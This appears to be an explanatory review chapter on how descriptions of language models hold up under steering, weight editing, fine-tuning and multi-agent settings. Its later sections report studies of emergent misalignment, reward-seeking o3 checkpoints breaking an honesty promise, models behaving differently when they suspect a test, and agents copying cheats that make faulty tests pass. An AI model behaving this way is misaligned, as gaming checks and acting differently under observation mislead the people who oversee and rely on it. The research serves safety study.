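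### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants formal replies can also ask for them in the prompt or fine-tune the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using sets of 500 concepts. A judge model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, answering the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a reply that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the request would get no credit.

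Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second, while features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The simple kind of steering vector, the difference between two averages, was among the best ways to detect a concept in a text but did much worse at producing it, so being able to read a concept from the activations is evidently not enough to control it.

Steering methods then improved. Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. The change it makes to the activations varies from word to word. In one set of tests, the version that steers every layer beat prompting on all three models.

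However, a broader comparison changes the ranking. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on language quality, knowledge, reasoning, safety and more. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, also did more damage overall. This overall measure gives every side effect equal weight, so a developer who cares about only one of them might choose differently.

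Yang and colleagues also tested whether methods trained in English worked on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table shows results for the smaller model. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and HyperSteer uses a second network to generate the steering vector. Both measures use the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score: English | Gain: other languages | Loss in relevance to the request: English | Loss: other languages |
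|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The intended effect was almost unchanged in the other languages, but the replies drifted further from the request. A developer who checked only the target behaviour would conclude that steering still worked after the distribution shift. Most of the other methods showed the same pattern, although the intended effect of one fell by more than half.

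A description of the activations may be correct even if steering with it works less well than prompting. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. The side effects are stronger evidence against the descriptions, because a label such as "formality" implies that steering changes formality and little else.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

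Steering has to adjust the activations every time a model runs, whereas an edit changes the weights permanently. Many editing methods first look for the layer that stores a fact and then change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the search helps. They located facts with a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
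2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability rises to 0.5, the layers have restored 0.499 of the lost 0.922, which is a tracing effect of 54%. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

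Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one chosen layer so that the model gives a false answer, such as another city. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 90%.

They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that seem to be stored there. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, edits worked slightly worse for those facts, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing results and edit success. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results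 raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate makes the test less informative than it looks. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so the lack of variation is unlikely to explain the whole finding.

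They also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing did help predict success at this task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. The finding fits the idea that a causal description holds only for a stated set of interventions. Tracing identifies activations that can restore a fact after noise has removed it, but the best weights to edit when overriding the fact may be elsewhere on the path to the answer.

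Later work has found further problems with tracing, but also one case in which it matched editing well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. This is only an illustration, but such variation is a problem for editing because an editor has to choose a layer without knowing how users will phrase their questions.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing results were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with weak tracing results. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw in tracing probably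 doesn't explain the difference.

The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings because it compares different layers, while their correlations compare different facts at the same layer. Tracing could correctly identify the best layer for facts in general and still not help with a particular fact. Current methods often need only a layer that works well in general. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), tracing either identifies the layer to edit or motivates a fixed choice of layer.

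### What happens after a deletion

Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that deleting part of a network is the simplest intervention, but a small drop in performance does not show that the part was unimportant.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled one layer's attention, the step that gathers information from earlier words, by replacing its output with output from other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with how far that score fell.

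When a middle layer was deleted, changes in later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss. Deleting a layer that normally adds 10 points to the answer's score would thus lower the score by only about 3. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score, which now lowered it less.

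This resembles the way people adapt to an economic policy. When a government tries to hold unemployment down with inflation, wage setters come to expect the inflation and offset its effect. In both cases, anyone who assumes that nothing else will change will predict too large an effect.

But the wage setters offset the policy because they have learned about it and changed how they make decisions. The network's weights are the same before and after the deletion, and its later layers perform the same calculation on different inputs. McGrath and colleagues point out that such deletions never occur in normal use, and that the network's developers had not trained it with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts by accident, which would make the ability to compensate useful.

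A researcher can repeat the same deletion a thousand times without the network learning to respond differently, and can add the measured compensation to the description. Lucas's economist cannot measure people's response to a new policy in advance, because the old data do not contain it. The equations for each layer still hold after a deletion, a property Haavelmo called autonomy, but the summary "this layer adds 10 points" may not. The researcher loses this advantage if further training changes the weights.

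Layers also offset one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output sometimes made the next layer push in the direction of the missing output.

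The correction depends on the direction of the change. The next layer cancels changes completely in some directions and amplifies them by about half in others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering has sometimes required ten times a feature's highest natural value, though they didn't test the idea. If they are right, a weak push may have little effect because the next layer cancels it, and a push strong enough to overcome the correction may take the network outside its natural range.

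### Edits that did what their descriptions predicted

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that sparse autoencoders had done badly in *AxBench* partly because their features had poor labels. They took new labels from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer websites where people tag posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag as its label if it was active in most posts with that tag and few other posts. They kept only features that did well on a test of how strongly they affect the model's output.

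They then used these features to steer a Gemma model as it responded to unrelated instructions. They chose each feature's strength on some of the instructions and measured the result on others. The model tended to write about the topic on the label, even when they selected features by label without the output test. The overall scores were close to those of LoRA but below those of prompting.

The kind of label probably helped, because a feature that is active in posts about a topic, such as baseball, should also make a model write about that topic. In Anthropic's evaluation, the gender bias feature was active when a text discussed bias, but the test measured whether the model's answers were biased. A text can discuss bias in order to criticise it, so the label wasn't enough to predict which way the score would move.

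Researchers have reduced bias with vectors built for that purpose. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, made eight vectors, one for each kind of social bias, and tuned them on a single set of test questions. The average improvement was 12.8% on that test, 8.3% on a second and 1% on a third, and the vectors did better than prompting each time. The prediction that they would reduce bias therefore held on new data, though the benefit was smaller. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, found a direction for gender that let them adjust a model's predictions precisely and reduce gender bias.

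Some behaviours are also easier to steer than others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) could easily make a model invent facts or deceive, but steering often failed for rules that require planning, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. They found no link between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay in the activations and how well steering worked. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that a clear separation should make steering more reliable.

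Removal has had successes too, but an easy test can make a description look better than it is. Using a method called SHIFT, researchers deleted gender-related features from a classifier they had trained on biased data, and it became less biased, as they had predicted. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to validate the method. Features that detect only particular words, such as "she", might be enough to pass it, even if they miss subtler signs of gender.

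Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that SAE features could help reveal when a model was relying on a patient's race in clinical applications. But steering those features to reduce the bias made little difference in realistic tasks.

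## Retraining models and putting them in groups: whether descriptions of character carry over, 2025 to 2026

Steering and editing act on a chosen part of a network, whereas fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once to fit new examples, so a description that was accurate before fine-tuning may not be accurate afterwards. People often describe a model's character with terms such as "helpful", "honest" or "seeks reward". Each description is an aggregate model of behaviour across thousands of situations, and developers want to know whether it will still apply after more training or when the model works alongside others.

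### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned helpful chat models to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models wrote insecure code but unexpectedly also gave toxic answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

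Fine-tuning on secure code, as a control, did not produce the effect, so training on code alone is not enough to cause it. A second control used insecure code that the training examples presented as educational, and it did not produce the effect either. Flawed code is a reasonable reply to a teacher who asks for it, but in the original data the assistant gave it to people who had not asked for it. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would do this.

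Wang and colleagues looked for that "something" inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment, and called it the "toxic persona" feature. In the model's original training text, this feature was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that try to give the assistant a different character.

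Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misaligned answers. Because steering worked in both directions, these features are unlikely to be mere by-products of the fine-tuning.

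The persona account is as aggregated as the description it replaces, since it also summarises a model in a few words, but it uses a variable that the training changes. The lake model that predicted the jump improved on the straight line in a similar way.

A developer also needs to know what new training data will do to a model before using it. In work that Anthropic published in 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the search for "persona vectors", turning a description of a trait, such as "evil", into a direction in the model's activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this direction is the difference between two averages, as with the simple steering vectors for formality. Anthropic demonstrated several uses of the vectors on two open models with seven and eight billion weights, including identifying training data that would shift a trait.

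One can make such a prediction by comparing the model's average activations on the new training replies with those on its own replies to the same prompts. If the averages are (4, 1) for the new replies and (2, 1) for the model's own, training will tend to push the model along (2, 0). A persona vector of (1, 0) for "evil" would then give a warning, while a vector of (0, 1) would not. The method can warn only about traits that someone has thought to name. A developer in 2024 who was worried about insecure code might well have had no reason to check for "evil".

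### What a model does when it thinks the grader has changed its mind

Insecure code was a deliberately bad example for a model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often a program, such as a set of tests for code.

This training can produce two problems that are easy to confuse. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it works out what the grader will reward and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could fake a passing result but does not, because a grader would probably notice. Its behaviour is what its designers wanted, so it is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

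Ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from an honest one, because "does what the user wants" and "does what the grader rewards" predict the same actions as long as graders, users and developers all want the same thing. The two groups in the imaginary economy were just as hard to tell apart while their incomes rose and fell together.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two descriptions by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proceeded as follows:

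1. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model that aims to please users might treat the grader's preference as the users' preference too. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

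They then applied it to several checkpoints (copies saved during training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers or against European law.

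In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader and the leaders favored.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
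|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the first rate minus that of the second. Højmark and colleagues use this scale for the coding styles because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. Going from 50% to 67% counts about the same as going from 90% to 95%, since both roughly double the odds.

The late checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when it believed that graders reward honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief and called it "honest" would be making the same mistake as Lucas's economist, whose data all came from a time when people expected 2% inflation. The description "does what it thinks the grader rewards" is more autonomous, because it holds under both sets of documents.

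Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking over a stated range of tasks, not as a fixed trait of a model. They say that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

The rise in reward-seeking may also be specific to some training runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking.

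### Models that suspect a test

Højmark and colleagues did not tell each model about the grader in its prompt, though that would have been much easier, because they were concerned that a capable model would recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted. In examples they selected, one model decided to follow users because it expected graders to reward that. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred, so both models would have looked less reward-seeking than they were.

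Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected a test, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The size of the problem depends on how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90% of tests but only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in 1.9% of tests and 9.1% of real cases. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, the test results are still valid.

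Economists face a similar difficulty with Lucas's firms, which respond to the rule they think the government is following. Lucas's remedy was for governments to be open about their rule, but a test of a model's conduct is most useful when the model cannot tell it from real work. AI researchers can also give two copies of a model opposite beliefs and measure the difference, which Lucas could not do with firms.

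### How a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

Comparing checkpoints shows that a trait has become more common, but not why. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for the change. Let s be a score for how strongly a reply shows some trait, and T the model's average score. Let ω be the probability of a reply after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

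change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s).

The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if training favours replies that show the trait. The second term accounts for replies whose score changes after the update. It is zero for traits that one can judge from the text alone, because a flattering reply is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait measured inside the network, since training can change how the network represents that trait. The derivation assumes that training does not produce any reply that was impossible before. Biologists know the result as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

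In this invented example, the grader rewards only correct answers. One training step makes every correct reply 10% more likely and every wrong reply 10% less likely.

| Kind of reply | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Correct, not flattering | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Wrong, not flattering | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

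The grader does not score flattery, but flattery still rises from 40% to 42% of replies because it was more common in correct replies than in wrong ones. If it had been equally common in both, its share would not have changed.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The model earned a reward only for the right answer. They measured how much a wrong hint could sway the model towards a wrong answer, and the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes over 100 training steps.

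This is less of a forecast than it sounds, because calculating ω required the model from after each step as well as the one from before. The equation therefore accounted for changes that had already happened. The covariance also changes during training. In the flattery example, if training keeps favouring all correct replies equally, flattery will level off at 60%, its share among correct replies. Extending the first step in a straight line would instead take it to 100% after 30 steps.

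The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Its developers combined two quantities, how common a behaviour already is and how much better than the alternatives it scores with the grader. In their formula, the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training is proportional to

(share of attempts that show it) × (their average advantage in score).

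Training therefore pushes a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts one fiftieth as much as an equally successful behaviour that appears in 50%. The developers report that they predicted the outcome more accurately when they used both quantities, because some behaviours became far more or less common during training.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so developers can act on the cause. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

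For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, divided equally among its training environments. Each environment has its own trick, which the model tries in 10% of its attempts there. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in every environment, but the model tries it in only 0.1% of attempts. With 10 environments, training can reinforce each trick 100 times and reward-seeking 10 times. With 1,000 environments, it can reinforce each trick only once, but reward-seeking still 10 times. *Physics of RL*, an online post about a different toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare.

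This may help explain why reward-seeking grew in o3, though neither model establishes that it did. It also suggests how to choose better descriptions. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers should describe models in terms that correspond to how training works. A "cognitive pattern" is a computation that influences what a model does in certain contexts, and training can strengthen or weaken that influence. "Honest" may cover several such patterns, and a training run could strengthen some and weaken others.

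### Agents that see one another's work

A model's behaviour can also change greatly without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

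Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the file:

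| Accepted cheats in the file | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even this behavior may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

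The description "rarely cheats" failed in Vaid's experiments because the tests behind it covered too narrow a range of conditions. Part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. In many of the other experiments, the "teammate" was only text that Vaid had placed in a file. Testers could therefore have found the problem with one agent at a time, if they had shown it other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends. The experiments do not show that a group of agents has a character of its own that no test of a single agent could reveal.

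Both a cheat's label and its code seem to affect whether agents copy it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents may still copy a rejected cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

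A group does add something once agents respond to one another over several rounds, because each new cheat becomes an example for others. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If e is the share of agents with a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is

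0.44e + 0.02(1 − e).

This has the same form as the equation for the two-group economy, and again no single rate describes the whole. But here the agents' own behaviour changes e. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Warnings from honest agents kept the figure at 12%, but their timing matters. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

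The cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without exposure. The rates in the networks also depended on the task. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other problem Vaid used there.
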